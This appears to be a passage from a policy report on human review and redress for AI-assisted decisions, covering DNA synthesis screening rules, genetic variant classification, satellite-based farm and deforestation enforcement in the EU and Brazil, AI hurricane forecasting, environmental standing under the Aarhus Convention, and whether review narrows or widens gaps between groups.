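On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders to the authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Violators can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

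The 2024 framework that this policy replaces relied mainly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NIST will now also "red-team" suppliers and their software, testing them as an adversary would. This resembles testing a reviewer by planting errors among their cases, with the advantage that an outside agency runs the test.

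NIST may not have the money to do this well. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University said the agency's funding was uncertain, and that Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected a lot of extra work for biosafety officers.

The policy also leaves out privately funded laboratories and companies. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to them. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of DNA manufacturers asked for a legal requirement.

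The UK and the EU had gone less far by July 2026, when Acelas and colleagues wrote that no jurisdiction explicitly required suppliers to screen customers. The proposed European Biotech Act would make suppliers assess whether a customer has a legitimate need, but it was still a draft. More than 50 countries have export controls that make some screening necessary, according to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*. Those controls apply to shipments abroad, so they do little to stop a dangerous customer in the supplier's own country. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards anyway to keep access to the American market.

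The EU's AI Act may not help a refused customer either. Acelas and colleagues believe that AI customer checks fall outside its high-risk category because the Act doesn't list DNA supply and because a person makes the final decision. They think either reason would be enough. If they are right about the second, adding a human reviewer would exempt the software from the rules meant to make human review effective.

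### From a genetic variant to an operation

Genetic testing has a different problem, because the person at risk is known but cannot check the decision. Suppose a woman whose mother and aunt had breast cancer takes a test, and the laboratory finds a variant (a difference from the usual sequence) in her BRCA1 gene. If the variant disables the gene, her risk of breast and ovarian cancer is high, and she may decide to have her breasts and ovaries removed. If the variant is harmless, it gives her no reason for surgery.

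AI predicts whether the variant is likely to damage the gene, and other software searches the medical literature for patients who had it. A laboratory scientist then puts the variant into one of five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic (disease-causing) or pathogenic. Scientists usually follow guidelines from two American professional bodies, the ACMG and the AMP. These guidelines treat a computer prediction as "supporting" evidence, the weakest grade (İlgen, Tolias and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*). A validated experiment that shows what the variant does can count as "strong" evidence.

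Tavtigian and colleagues showed in 2018 that these grades can be read as odds. In their model, a variant starts with a 10% probability of causing disease, and each piece of evidence multiplies the odds.

| Evidence that the variant is harmful | Odds multiplied by | Probability that it causes disease |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 | 10% |
| One AI prediction (supporting) | 2.1 | 19% |
| One validated experiment (strong) | 18.7 | 68% |
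| One experiment and two supporting findings | 81 | 90% |

"Likely pathogenic" starts at about 90%, and a single supporting prediction can't bring a variant close to that. This limit helps guard against deference even if the scientist trusts the AI completely, but it isn't absolute. Since 2022, ClinGen, an American expert programme, has allowed extreme scores from some well-tested prediction tools to count as moderate or even strong evidence.

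The calculation also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. İlgen and colleagues warn that databases contain conflicting classifications and that better language software may simply retrieve these conflicts. Suppose an old database entry wrongly calls the woman's variant harmful. The scientist might find that error in a literature search and again in the output of a model trained on the same database, and so count it as two separate pieces of evidence.

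More experiments would help most. Laboratories can now test thousands of variants of a gene at once, but İlgen and colleagues note that many genes have no such test, and that experts still have to reconcile the results with what happens to patients.

### When the classification changes

Laboratories sometimes reclassify genetic variants, mostly uncertain ones. Mersch and colleagues (2018) studied about 1.45 million people whom one American laboratory had tested for inherited cancer risk. The laboratory later reclassified 25% of the uncertain results it had reported. Of the uncertain variants that changed class, 91% moved towards harmless and 9% towards harmful. Fewer than 1% of the variants first classed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic changed category. Surgery based on an uncertain result alone is therefore unlikely to be worthwhile, and doctors normally advise against it.

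An appeal would do little for a patient whose genetic variant has been misclassified, because she has no new evidence to offer. The evidence that corrects the mistake usually comes from other families or from experiments, and somebody at the laboratory has to look at the variant again. The laboratory then typically sends an amended report to the doctor who ordered the test, who has to find the patient. By then the doctor may have retired or the patient may have moved. Professional bodies encourage recontacting patients but have generally not made it a firm duty, so a patient with an uncertain result may benefit from asking for a new review every few years.

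Reclassifying a variant can correct the result for everyone who carries it, an advantage over an insurance appeal, which corrects a single decision. In Mersch's study, changes to about 2,000 uncertain variants affected nearly 47,000 reports, or about 23 per variant. AI could speed this up by rechecking old variants whenever new evidence appears, but the laboratory would still need scientists to confirm the changes and up-to-date contact details for the patients.

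### Why ancestry affects the result

One of the best clues that a variant is harmless is that many healthy people have it. To use it, scientists need data from people with similar ancestry to the patient, but the large databases include far more people of European descent than of most other backgrounds. İlgen and colleagues list under-represented populations among the main gaps in these databases.

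Suppose 1 in 200 people in some population carry a harmless variant. A database with 10,000 people from that population would include about 50 carriers, enough to reassure the scientist. A database with only 100 of them would have a 61% chance of including no carriers. If it included none, the variant would look rare, and the laboratory would probably call it uncertain.

The result can also be a false diagnosis. Manrai and colleagues (2016) examined genetic tests for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. Some patients had received reports of harmful variants that laboratories later reclassified as benign, and all of these patients were of African or unspecified ancestry. The variants were considerably more common among Black Americans than white Americans, so including even a modest number of Black participants in the comparison data could have prevented the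 mistakes.

A scientist reviewing the AI's output can't fix this by being more sceptical, because the scientist and the AI rely on the same incomplete data. The scientist can honestly report the variant as uncertain, but the patient still won't get the guidance that someone from a better-studied population would.

### Laboratories that AI directs

In an AI-directed laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Suppose a university uses such a system to make an enzyme tolerate heat. People would normally still approve the goal, the organism, the budget and the materials that go into the machines, but they could hardly approve every experiment. If the software proposed 500 versions of the enzyme a night and a scientist spent two minutes on each, the review would take almost 17 hours.

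Human approval is more practical when the software needs something new, such as DNA. The new American policy covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside the laboratory. These machines must refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under set conditions. But the check is automated, and a person may see the job only if the software flags it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes, says the policy applies only to new machines, so laboratories can keep using the ones they have.

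Under SecureDNA's exemptions, a person's approval can be far removed from the individual experiment. A biosafety officer approves the laboratory's list of organisms in advance. The officer, the head of the laboratory and the institution's lawyers then get a notice of each exempted order, but nobody at the institution has to review the order before it goes through. The system requires a physical security key or a one-time password to confirm who is ordering, which keeps a person involved at this step only if the laboratory doesn't give the password to the software.

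Biosafety committees review risky projects before they start. They see which organisms the laboratory will use, what it plans to do with them and how it will contain them, but not the choices that the software hasn't made yet. A research ethics committee may never see the project, since these committees mainly review studies on people and the enzyme work involves only bacteria.

A biosafety committee could instead approve limits by listing the permitted organisms and genetic changes, and require the system to stop and wait for a person whenever a proposal falls outside the list. Something other than the AI that proposes the experiments would have to enforce those limits. The committee could also inspect a random sample of the experiments afterwards to check whether the work had drifted from what it approved.

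A US policy on high-risk life sciences research, issued in July 2026, calls for monitoring AI dangers. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), National Institutes of Health director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that the policy would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting this research. But researchers can report that their work has become dangerous only if they notice, which is harder when software chose the experiments overnight.

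People who live near the laboratory are even less likely to notice. NIH guidelines have long required biosafety committees to include at least two members from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. Those members may be the only people able to object on the neighbours' behalf before an accident, and they see the same application as the other members.

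## Environmental work: monitoring land, enforcing rules and issuing warnings

Environmental agencies have put far more work into hearing from people they penalise, such as farmers who lose a subsidy, than from people they fail to protect, such as those living downstream of an illegally cleared forest.

### Farm payments in the EU

Many payments under the EU's Common Agricultural Policy come with conditions, such as growing the crop the farmer declared or mowing a meadow. Since 2023, member states have had to check these conditions with an Area Monitoring System, which tracks each parcel by satellite. FAO's *CAP Area Monitoring Services* describes one platform that identifies crop types and stages of cultivation and can cover from one parcel to millions.

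The farmer marks each parcel on a map and declares its use. Software compares the declaration with images from the whole season. A mown meadow, for example, suddenly looks less green and then recovers. If the images fit the declaration, the paying agency can pay without anyone looking at the parcel. If they don't fit or are unclear, the agency tells the farmer. The farmer can then correct the claim before any penalty, or send a geotagged photograph, which records its place and time. An official examines any remaining cases and may visit the field.

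The agency must be able to trust the photograph. It needs to know whether anyone has changed the image, its location or its date, according to *Geotagged Photo Application*, Planet's documentation for one such app.

This procedure avoids two weaknesses of insurance appeals. The agency contacts farmers before it decides, so they don't have to find out about an error and start an appeal themselves. The photograph also gives the official a source of evidence other than the satellite.

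Farmers can't use photographs to correct the system's mistakes if the agency asks for them too late. Tridge's *System AMS mistook buckwheat for beets and a tree for rapeseed* reports complaints from Polish farmers' representatives that the system confused buckwheat with sugar beet, fruit trees with rapeseed, and rye with wheat. The farmers got "yellow" or "red" signals by email and text message, and the paying agency asked them for geotagged photographs. By then, many of the fields already held the next crop, so photographs couldn't prove what had grown there before.

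The Polish complaints are examples and don't show how often the system is wrong. EU law requires each country to assess the quality of its system every year, but even a high accuracy figure can be misleading because most farmers follow the rules. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 parcels break a condition, and the software flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 98,000. It classifies 94.9% of all parcels correctly, but 4,900 of its 6,700 flags (73%) are false. At these rates, an agency that cut payments without asking the farmer would mostly punish farmers who had followed the rules.

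The software would also miss 200 parcels that broke the rules, and nobody would appeal those payments.

Small fields are harder to read in satellite images because a single pixel may cover both the crop and the hedge beside it. *AI Super-Resolution of Satellite Imagery* (Pekel and Kayitakire, 2025), published by the European Commission's research centre, covers one possible remedy, sharpening the images with AI. But some of the detail in a sharpened image comes from the software's guesses, so an official who uses it to check a classification may be checking one AI output against another.

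### From a satellite alert to an embargo

Brazil uses satellite monitoring mainly to stop illegal deforestation. Its space research institute runs two programmes. DETER issues daily alerts to support enforcement, while PRODES produces the official deforestation rate, according to IPAM's *Decline in deforestation alerts highlights the impact of public policies*.

Brazil's federal environmental agency, IBAMA, can respond to a detection with an embargo, an order that bars the owner from using the cleared area. Mongabay's *Brazil bill aims to ban satellite tool used to slow Amazon deforestation* (2026) describes how staff find a recently cleared area in satellite images and check whether anyone had a licence to clear it. If nobody did, they can issue the embargo without visiting the site, and the owner can contest it afterwards. Banks then refuse to lend for the area, and slaughterhouses and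 grain traders may stop buying from it. Fines are much less of a threat. A representative of the agents' association told Mongabay that offenders usually pay less than 5% of what they owe, and often nothing.

IBAMA issues about 4,000 embargoes a year in the Amazon, around half of them remotely. An agent who travels to the site averages two a day, at a cost of about 50 reais per hectare, while an agent at a desk can issue up to ten, at 3.54 reais per hectare. The savings in time and money matter to an agency with 750 inspectors for the whole country. An agent issuing ten a day still has about 48 minutes for each case, far more than Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a claim.

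IBAMA defends the method in *Ofício 2732*, an official letter that cites an overall accuracy of 94.5% for PRODES, cross-checks against the registers of rural properties and forestry licences, analysis by specialists, and the owner's right to a full defence in the later proceedings. The accuracy figure is the weakest of these points because, as with the farm parcels, it doesn't show what share of detections are false. The licence check matters more, because a satellite can show that trees have gone but not whether the owner had permission to cut them. Mongabay reports that about 90% of forest clearing in the Amazon is illegal, so a confirmed clearing without a licence is strong grounds for an embargo, provided the licence register is complete.

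Deforestation in the Amazon fell from 1.25 million hectares in 2022 to 289,000 in 2025, according to the *Relatório Anual do Desmatamento no Brasil* (2026), an annual report by the Brazilian land-mapping network MapBiomas. Remote embargoes probably helped, but the government strengthened other enforcement over the same period, so the fall doesn't show how much the embargoes contributed.

### Whether the owner should be heard first

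In May 2025, politicians and farmers from the state of Pará travelled to the capital to protest against embargoes on 544 properties in the municipality of Altamira. Their complaint led to a bill, PL 2564/2025, that would have banned remote embargoes. The version that Brazil's lower house passed in May 2026 drops the ban. Observatório do Clima (2026), a network of environmental groups that opposes the bill, says IBAMA would instead have to notify the owner and allow time for a reply before imposing an embargo based on remote detection. The bill went to a Senate rapporteur on August 18 and must pass through two committees, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2564, de 2025* (2026).

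The owners have a reasonable argument, because an embargo cuts off their credit before anyone has heard their side, and a mistaken one could make them miss a planting season even if they eventually win. Observatório do Clima replies that prior notice would remove the main advantage of satellite enforcement, speed. The problem would be worst on illegally occupied public land, where IBAMA may not know whom to notify.

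The environmental groups are right that the two possible mistakes are unequal, because IBAMA can lift an embargo in a day but can't put back an old forest. This justifies an immediate order to stop clearing, but it less clearly justifies an immediate loss of credit. IBAMA could stop the clearing at once and give the owner a few weeks to respond before the bank finds out. This would protect owners with a valid licence but reduce the financial pressure that makes embargoes effective.

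A good-practice guide from MapBiomas (2023) instead distinguishes between registered and unregistered land. If the property is in the land register, the authority notifies the owner and opens a case before it issues the embargo. If the land is unregistered, it issues the embargo immediately and publishes a notice in the official gazette with a deadline for a response. This makes sense, since a delay would achieve little without a registered owner to hear from. However, registered properties accounted for 85.7% of the area cleared in 2025, so most of the clearing would go through the slower procedure.

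Delay by the agency is also a problem. On September 2, 2026, the Senate passed PL 6.531/2025, which covers landowners who seek a settlement to bring their land back into compliance. If the agency doesn't respond within 60 days, the owner would be freed from the economic penalties, including the block on credit, according to Senado Federal's *Aprovadas regras que facilitam regularização de áreas rurais embargadas* (2026). The deadline would help honest farmers waiting for a response, but it would also benefit offenders whenever the agency fell behind. Sending overdue cases to a separate reviewer would protect honest farmers without freeing offenders from the penalties.

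Another bill would require humans to supervise decisions with legal effects when authorities use AI in environmental protection. The Senate's science committee approved it on November 4, according to Senado Federal's *Avança projeto que prevê uso de IA e drones na proteção ambiental* (2026). The bill would change little for remote embargoes, since IBAMA's staff already decide each one.

### Satellite checks on farm loans

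Landowners can now lose access to credit even if their land is not under embargo. Since April 1, 2026, banks have had to consult PRODES data before granting certain government-backed farm loans to larger properties. If the data show that native vegetation was cleared on the property after July 31, 2019, the bank may require further documents before lending. AIBA's *Novas Regras do Crédito Rural com Base no PRODES/INPE* (2026), a notice from a growers' association in Bahia, warns that banks may block credit automatically even if the clearing was legal.

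According to an article from Abiove, which represents the vegetable oil industry, an owner can answer a satellite finding of clearing by proving that the authorities permitted it, showing that a plan to repair the damage is under way, or submitting a technical report that the satellite was wrong. AIBA (2026) advises its members to take their papers to the bank 60 to 90 days early and, as a last resort, to seek a court order if the bank won't examine them.

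DATAGRO, an agricultural consultancy, counted 5.4 million PRODES detections on rural properties up to October 2025. An expert it quotes says that ordinary work, such as clearing pasture or replacing an orchard, can trigger them. The total includes correct detections, so it doesn't measure the error rate, and the people making these complaints want looser rules. But their basic objection is sound because, as DATAGRO also reports, PRODES doesn't automatically separate legal from illegal clearing. This is one reason the national farm confederation asked the Supreme Court in April to suspend the rules.

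At IBAMA, a specialist checks for a licence before the owner suffers any loss. Under the credit rules, the first person to review the case may be a bank employee who has never interpreted a satellite image. This resembles the SCHUFA case, in which one organisation produced the score and another refused the loan. The bank can accept the owner's documents but can't correct the map, so the same detection could come up again at another bank.

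### Alerts that lead to nothing

MapBiomas collects alerts from several detection systems and checks them against high-resolution images. It published 46,170 validated alerts for 2025, covering 984,794 hectares. About 96% of the alerts showed some sign of irregularity, such as a missing licence or overlap with a protected area.

MapBiomas also compares the alerts with official records of licences and enforcement, including embargoes and fines. The last column of this table is calculated from MapBiomas's figures.

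| State | Cleared area 2019–2025 with enforcement | With a licence | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonas | 82.4% | 0.3% | 17.5% |
| Mato Grosso | 62.6% | 34.3% | 14.0% |
| Pará | 56.4% | 1.3% | 43.1% |
| Tocantins | 14.7% | 68.6% | 26.1% |
| Maranhão | 12.7% | 40.8% | 53.2% |
| Ceará | 13.9% | 17.9% | 70.7% |
| Brazil | 42.0% | 29.2% | 35.4% |

Some land appears under both enforcement and licences, so the rows add up to more than 100%. Across the country, about 3.9 million hectares had neither. This is a large improvement on 2019, when MapBiomas found a licence or enforcement for only 5% of the area. Satellites can detect clearings in both Ceará and Amazonas, but one in Ceará is still far more likely to get no official response.

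Even the enforcement column may overstate what enforcement achieved, because an overlap on a map doesn't prove that the clearing stopped or that anyone paid a fine. Of the registered properties with clearing between 2019 and 2025, 27.5% had clearing in more than one year.

Officials can review every alert correctly and still miss losses that the detection systems do not flag. In the Pampa, a region of southern Brazil that is mostly grassland, MapBiomas relies on two detection systems calibrated only for forest. These systems miss the destruction of grassland, which is the main problem there.

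A community harmed by clearing has little to appeal against when the authorities do nothing, because no one tells it when an agency has read an alert and set it aside. The community can look up the alert, report the clearing and ask public prosecutors to sue, but only if someone has the time and knowledge to do it. In 2025, the Indigenous territory of Porquinhos dos Canela-Apãnjekra in Maranhão had 24 alerts and lost 4,089 hectares of native vegetation. It was the worst-affected Indigenous territory for the third year in a row.

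Lawsuits are also difficult because a satellite records where and when land was cleared but not who cleared it. In one case in the federal court TRF1, the claim includes about 1.5 million reais for climate damage and at least 100,000 reais for collective moral damage, meaning harm to society as a whole. The defendant answered that she had given up the land in a verbal exchange in 2014. Even if such a claim succeeds, compensation for collective harm under Brazilian law generally goes to a public fund for repairing the damage, so the people downstream may receive none of it.

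### Storm warnings

A weather forecaster may have only hours to decide whether to trust an AI model. In *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, published by the National Weather Service, Hogsett says the US National Hurricane Center tested AI models with its partners before using them for any operational decision. Forecasters began using the models as guidance for their own forecasts during the 2025 season.

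AI models have since predicted storm tracks better than the forecasters who use them. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model was the most accurate on track and the center's official forecast came second, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). By September 2026 the model was ahead again in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Forecasters would have predicted tracks better on average by copying the model. Many of the doctors who used AI would likewise have done better on average by copying it.

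Forecasters have some good reasons to differ from the AI model. They avoid moving the predicted track back and forth every few hours, because people may stop believing a forecast that keeps changing. They also find it hard to check the model's reasoning. James Franklin, a former forecaster at the center, told Michigan Public (2025) that AI models are "something like a black box to a forecaster".

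But forecasters have a great advantage over doctors as reviewers, because they learn within days whether they or the model was right. The center compares its forecasts with the results every year, so it could work out how often its forecasters improved on a model's forecast and how often they made it worse, without planting any errors. The main limit is that the most dangerous storms are rare, so a model's good average record is weaker evidence of how well it forecasts them.

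The forecasting of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, is an encouraging example. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) reports that the company's model predicted the storm's rapid strengthening and its landfall, which helped the center warn Jamaica early. In the same piece, the head of Jamaica's weather service credits early evacuation and better preparation with saving lives. This is the developer's own account, and nobody knows exactly what forecasters would have done without the model.

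### Deciding when to warn

Even with an accurate forecast, officials must weigh the cost of an evacuation against the harm it would prevent. Suppose evacuating a coastal district costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm if the district flooded. Evacuation is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 5% (1 ÷ 20). Google DeepMind now generates 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone. If the district floods in 80 of them, the estimated risk is 8%, so officials should evacuate the district, even though 92% of evacuations at that level of risk will turn out to have been unnecessary.

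If officials issue warnings when the model estimates an 8% chance of flooding, most warnings will not be followed by a flood. A reviewer who judged each warning by whether the flood came would therefore call most of them mistakes. The model can estimate the chance of a flood, but people have to decide how much disruption they will accept to prevent a death, and they can decide this long before a storm.

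Santoro's *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* turns this point into a general argument against last-minute intervention in a crisis. Santoro, a professor of management, considers human overrides too slow and inconsistent, and believes people should work on a system's goals and trade-offs before it is switched on. If an experienced responder relies on a systematic clue, Santoro thinks the developers should build that clue into the model.

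Santoro's examples are hypothetical, but the argument works well for evacuation thresholds. It works less well for facts that arise on the day. If a river gauge has jammed or a road has collapsed, a local official may know hours before that information reaches the model. An agency could set the threshold in advance and still let officials intervene when they have information the model lacks.

Appealing a flood warning decision is useless after the flood, so redress has to take other forms. On October 29, 2024, Spain's weather agency issued its highest warning for parts of Valencia in the morning, but the regional government didn't send an alert to people's phones until after 8 pm. More than 220 people died in the province. The case shows what redress is still possible after a disaster, although AI was not the issue. A court investigation can establish who delayed and why, compensation can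 support the victims' families, and new procedures can make the next alert faster.

Compensation is far from certain. In November 1980, fishermen from Massachusetts drowned in a storm that the forecast had missed, while a government weather buoy in the area was faulty. Their families won at trial, but an appeals court overturned the award in 1986 because the law protected the government's choices about how to run its forecasting service. A family would also have to show that the victim would have received a better warning in time and acted on it.

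### When no one person is the victim

A flood has identifiable victims, but pollution may slightly raise the risk of illness for a million people, none of whom can prove that it made them ill. Clearing a forest may dry out a river years later. Sometimes the harm is to a fish species or to people not yet born, so no individual can appeal.

The Aarhus Convention offers a partial substitute. This 1998 treaty on environmental rights has 48 parties, mostly in Europe and Central Asia. The European Commission lists its three rights as access to environmental information, participation in decisions, and access to justice. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg note that Article 1 also protects the right of "present and future generations" to an environment adequate for their health and well-being.

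The right to information could be the most useful of the three for monitoring systems. People can ask a public authority for environmental information without explaining why they want it. A group could request every alert in a region and the agency's response to each, to find out which ones it ignored. A model's test results are less certain to count as environmental information.

Access to justice depends on standing, the right to bring a case. Courts traditionally required claimants to show that a decision harmed them personally. Under Article 9 of the convention, environmental groups that meet their country's conditions can challenge certain permits on the environment's behalf. The article also covers failures to act that break environmental law, which may include ignoring an alert.

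EU judges have sometimes read these rights broadly. In 2009, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that only groups with at least 2,000 members could appeal. In 2022, it ruled that a German group, Deutsche Umwelthilfe, must be able to challenge the approval of Volkswagen cars with software that reduced exhaust cleaning outside a certain range of temperatures. The group didn't have to trace an illness to one model of car, which a person who breathed the fumes could hardly have done.

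A group that has the right to sue can still face other obstacles. EEB (2025), a European federation of environmental groups, names standing, time, knowledge, costs and effective remedies as the main aspects of access to justice, and finds that problems persist across the EU. Time matters most when the harm is irreversible. If a court takes two years to rule that an agency should have stopped a clearing, the land will already have been cleared. The group needs an order that halts the work while the case continues, but some courts demand a financial guarantee that a small group can't afford.

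A group that fails in its national courts can complain to the convention's Compliance Committee free of charge. But the committee can't cancel a permit, and complaints can take years. EEB's *Aarhus Convention* (2026) reports that the committee has more cases than it can handle, partly because governments have not paid enough voluntary contributions. Governments also don't always accept its findings. Before a meeting of the parties in November 2025, the UK indicated that it would refuse to endorse findings against it, according to Solicitors Journal's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*. The committee has also found that the EU's system doesn't provide adequate remedies. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* describes how the EU responded in 2021 by expanding internal review, in which an EU institution reconsiders its own decision.

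Some countries have tried giving nature legal rights. In 2022, Spain made the Mar Menor, a polluted saltwater lagoon, a legal person and allowed anyone to go to court on its behalf. This solves the problem of who has standing to sue, but someone still has to notice the damage, pay for experts and bring the case.

Environmental groups also have to choose their cases. Brazil isn't a party to the convention, but its own law has let environmental associations sue since 1985. No association could bring more than a tiny fraction of the cases that 46,170 alerts a year might justify. A group would achieve more by challenging how an agency uses the system than by suing over individual alerts. For example, a successful case about the missing grassland alerts could lead to better monitoring of the whole Pampa, including places where nobody would have complained.

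## Whether the safeguard treats people equally

An agency that relies on complaints to find its mistakes will mostly find those that affect people with the time and knowledge to complain. Hospitals and insurers have the same problem, and their reviewers may also catch more errors for some patients than for others. Review and redress can therefore reduce harm in every group while widening the gap between groups.

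### A model with two groups

Suppose a hospital uses AI to recommend which patients should get extra care, and a wrong recommendation means that someone who needs the care doesn't get it. Applying the earlier formula for surviving errors to each group separately gives the share of its patients who still go without:

Harm left = e × (1 − c) × (1 − a × s)

The table explains the four terms and gives invented figures for each group.

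| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations (e) | 5% | 10% |
| Errors the reviewer catches (c) | 60% | 40% |
| Remaining victims who appeal (a) | 50% | 20% |
| Appeals that succeed (s) | 60% | 60% |
| Harm left | 1.4% | 5.3% |

The safeguard reduces harm by 3.6 percentage points in group A and 4.7 in group B, so the gap between them narrows from 5 points to 3.9. But group B's risk is twice group A's without the safeguard and about 3.8 times group A's with it.

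The ratio grows because human review and appeals both let through a larger share of the errors affecting group B. Reviewers miss 60% of these errors, compared with 40% in group A, which multiplies the ratio by 1.5. Appeals then leave 88% of the remaining victims in group B without a remedy, compared with 70% in group A, which multiplies the ratio by another 1.26.

Abolishing the safeguard would hurt group B the most, because it prevents the most harm there. But the ratio is evidence against the claim that the safeguard makes treatment equal. The safeguard can even create inequality where the AI had none. If the AI were wrong for 10% of patients in both groups, the harm left after the safeguard would be 2.8% in group A and 5.3% in group B.

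### Models that make more errors for some patients

Some medical AI is less accurate for certain groups because of what its developers trained it to predict. *When Innovation Leaves People Behind* (Dambha-Miller, Smith and Michels, 2026) describes the best-known case, a commercial model for choosing patients for extra care. The model used past spending on a patient as a measure of need. Spending also reflects access to care, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this raised Black patients' share of those who qualified for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

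Other errors start with the instruments. A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. In a study of 10,789 patients that Dambha-Miller and her co-authors cite, oximeters missed low oxygen in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients. An AI model that uses these readings inherits the error, and so does a doctor who checks the model's output against them. The patients with the highest e may then also have the lowest c, as happens when a scientist and an AI model both rely on a genetic database with too few people of African descent.

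A good overall score can hide large differences between groups. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (Kulkarni and Visweswaran, 2026) describes a study of 56 algorithms that detect abnormal heart rhythms. The study found a 39% difference in accuracy between Black and Asian subjects despite similar overall results. Such algorithms also missed disease more often in women.

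The findings on chatbots are mixed. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, covers one study in which GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from under-represented racial groups, and another that found no significant racial difference in its diagnostic accuracy. GPT-4 is now old, so a hospital can learn little from either study about a model it is about to buy.

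### Reviewers who catch fewer errors for some patients

Reviewers don't reliably notice this kind of bias, as Jabbour's study of clinicians showed using a model that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. They can also add their own bias through selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype.

In a Dutch study by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. An insurer's doctor who reviewed AI refusals in the same way would let through more wrong refusals for minority patients, even if the AI was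 wrong equally often for all groups.

The researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants and did not find the pattern. They suggest that the recent Dutch scandal over false accusations of benefits fraud had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the effect could also be weak or depend on who takes part.

Studies of judges also conflict. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in courts, reports that in one study of sentencing, judges who departed from an algorithm's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. In a trial of another tool, judges followed 70% of its recommendations, but access to it did not significantly change their errors in predicting who would reoffend, whatever the defendant's race or gender.

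In a European Commission study, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI system (EU Policy Lab, 2024). *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions, but their own prejudices still had an influence. The choice of system therefore affected how fair the decisions were, and human review was a poor safeguard against a biased system.

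The clearest medical counterexample is *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). Fifty American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman reading the same script. After advice from GPT-4, accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. The gains were almost identical, but the trial used only one case, with 25 physicians in each group. It also measured the overall gain from advice, not whether physicians were equally good at rejecting wrong advice about each patient, which is what c measures.

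Reviewers may also be least likely to catch errors where errors are most common. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. If the same happens in hospitals, a group that gets worse recommendations will also get less protection from review.

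The best evidence that people can make an algorithm fairer comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial with 4,681 participants in which American social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the workers could see a score from 1 to 20 of the risk that a child would enter foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children in these families. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income roughly halved, although these changes were not statistically significant.

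The social workers and the algorithm seem to have corrected different biases. With the score, workers investigated low-risk Black children less often than before, at rates similar to those for other low-risk children, though Black children made up only 4% of the sample. Grimon and Mills estimate that Hispanic and low-income families would have faced more investigations if the algorithm had decided alone, but the trial didn't test this.

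Conditions in that trial were unusually good for review. Teams of about five people discussed each family and had information the algorithm lacked, such as what the caller had just reported. An insurer's doctor who works alone reading refusals has neither advantage.

### Who appeals and who wins

In American health insurance, poorer patients have more denials to challenge. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) covers 1.5 million privately insured patients who had services such as cancer screening, which should be free under federal law. Insurers denied 2.11% of claims from households with incomes below $30,000 and 1.02% from those with at least $100,000. The denial rate was 1.13% for White patients, 2.04% for Black patients, 2.44% for Hispanic patients and 2.72% for Asian patients.

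These gaps narrowed but did not disappear when the researchers compared patients with the same insurer, area and type of service. Billing mistakes by doctors' offices caused many of the denials. The data end in 2020 and don't show whether software was involved. Doctors resubmitted only about a third of the denied claims.

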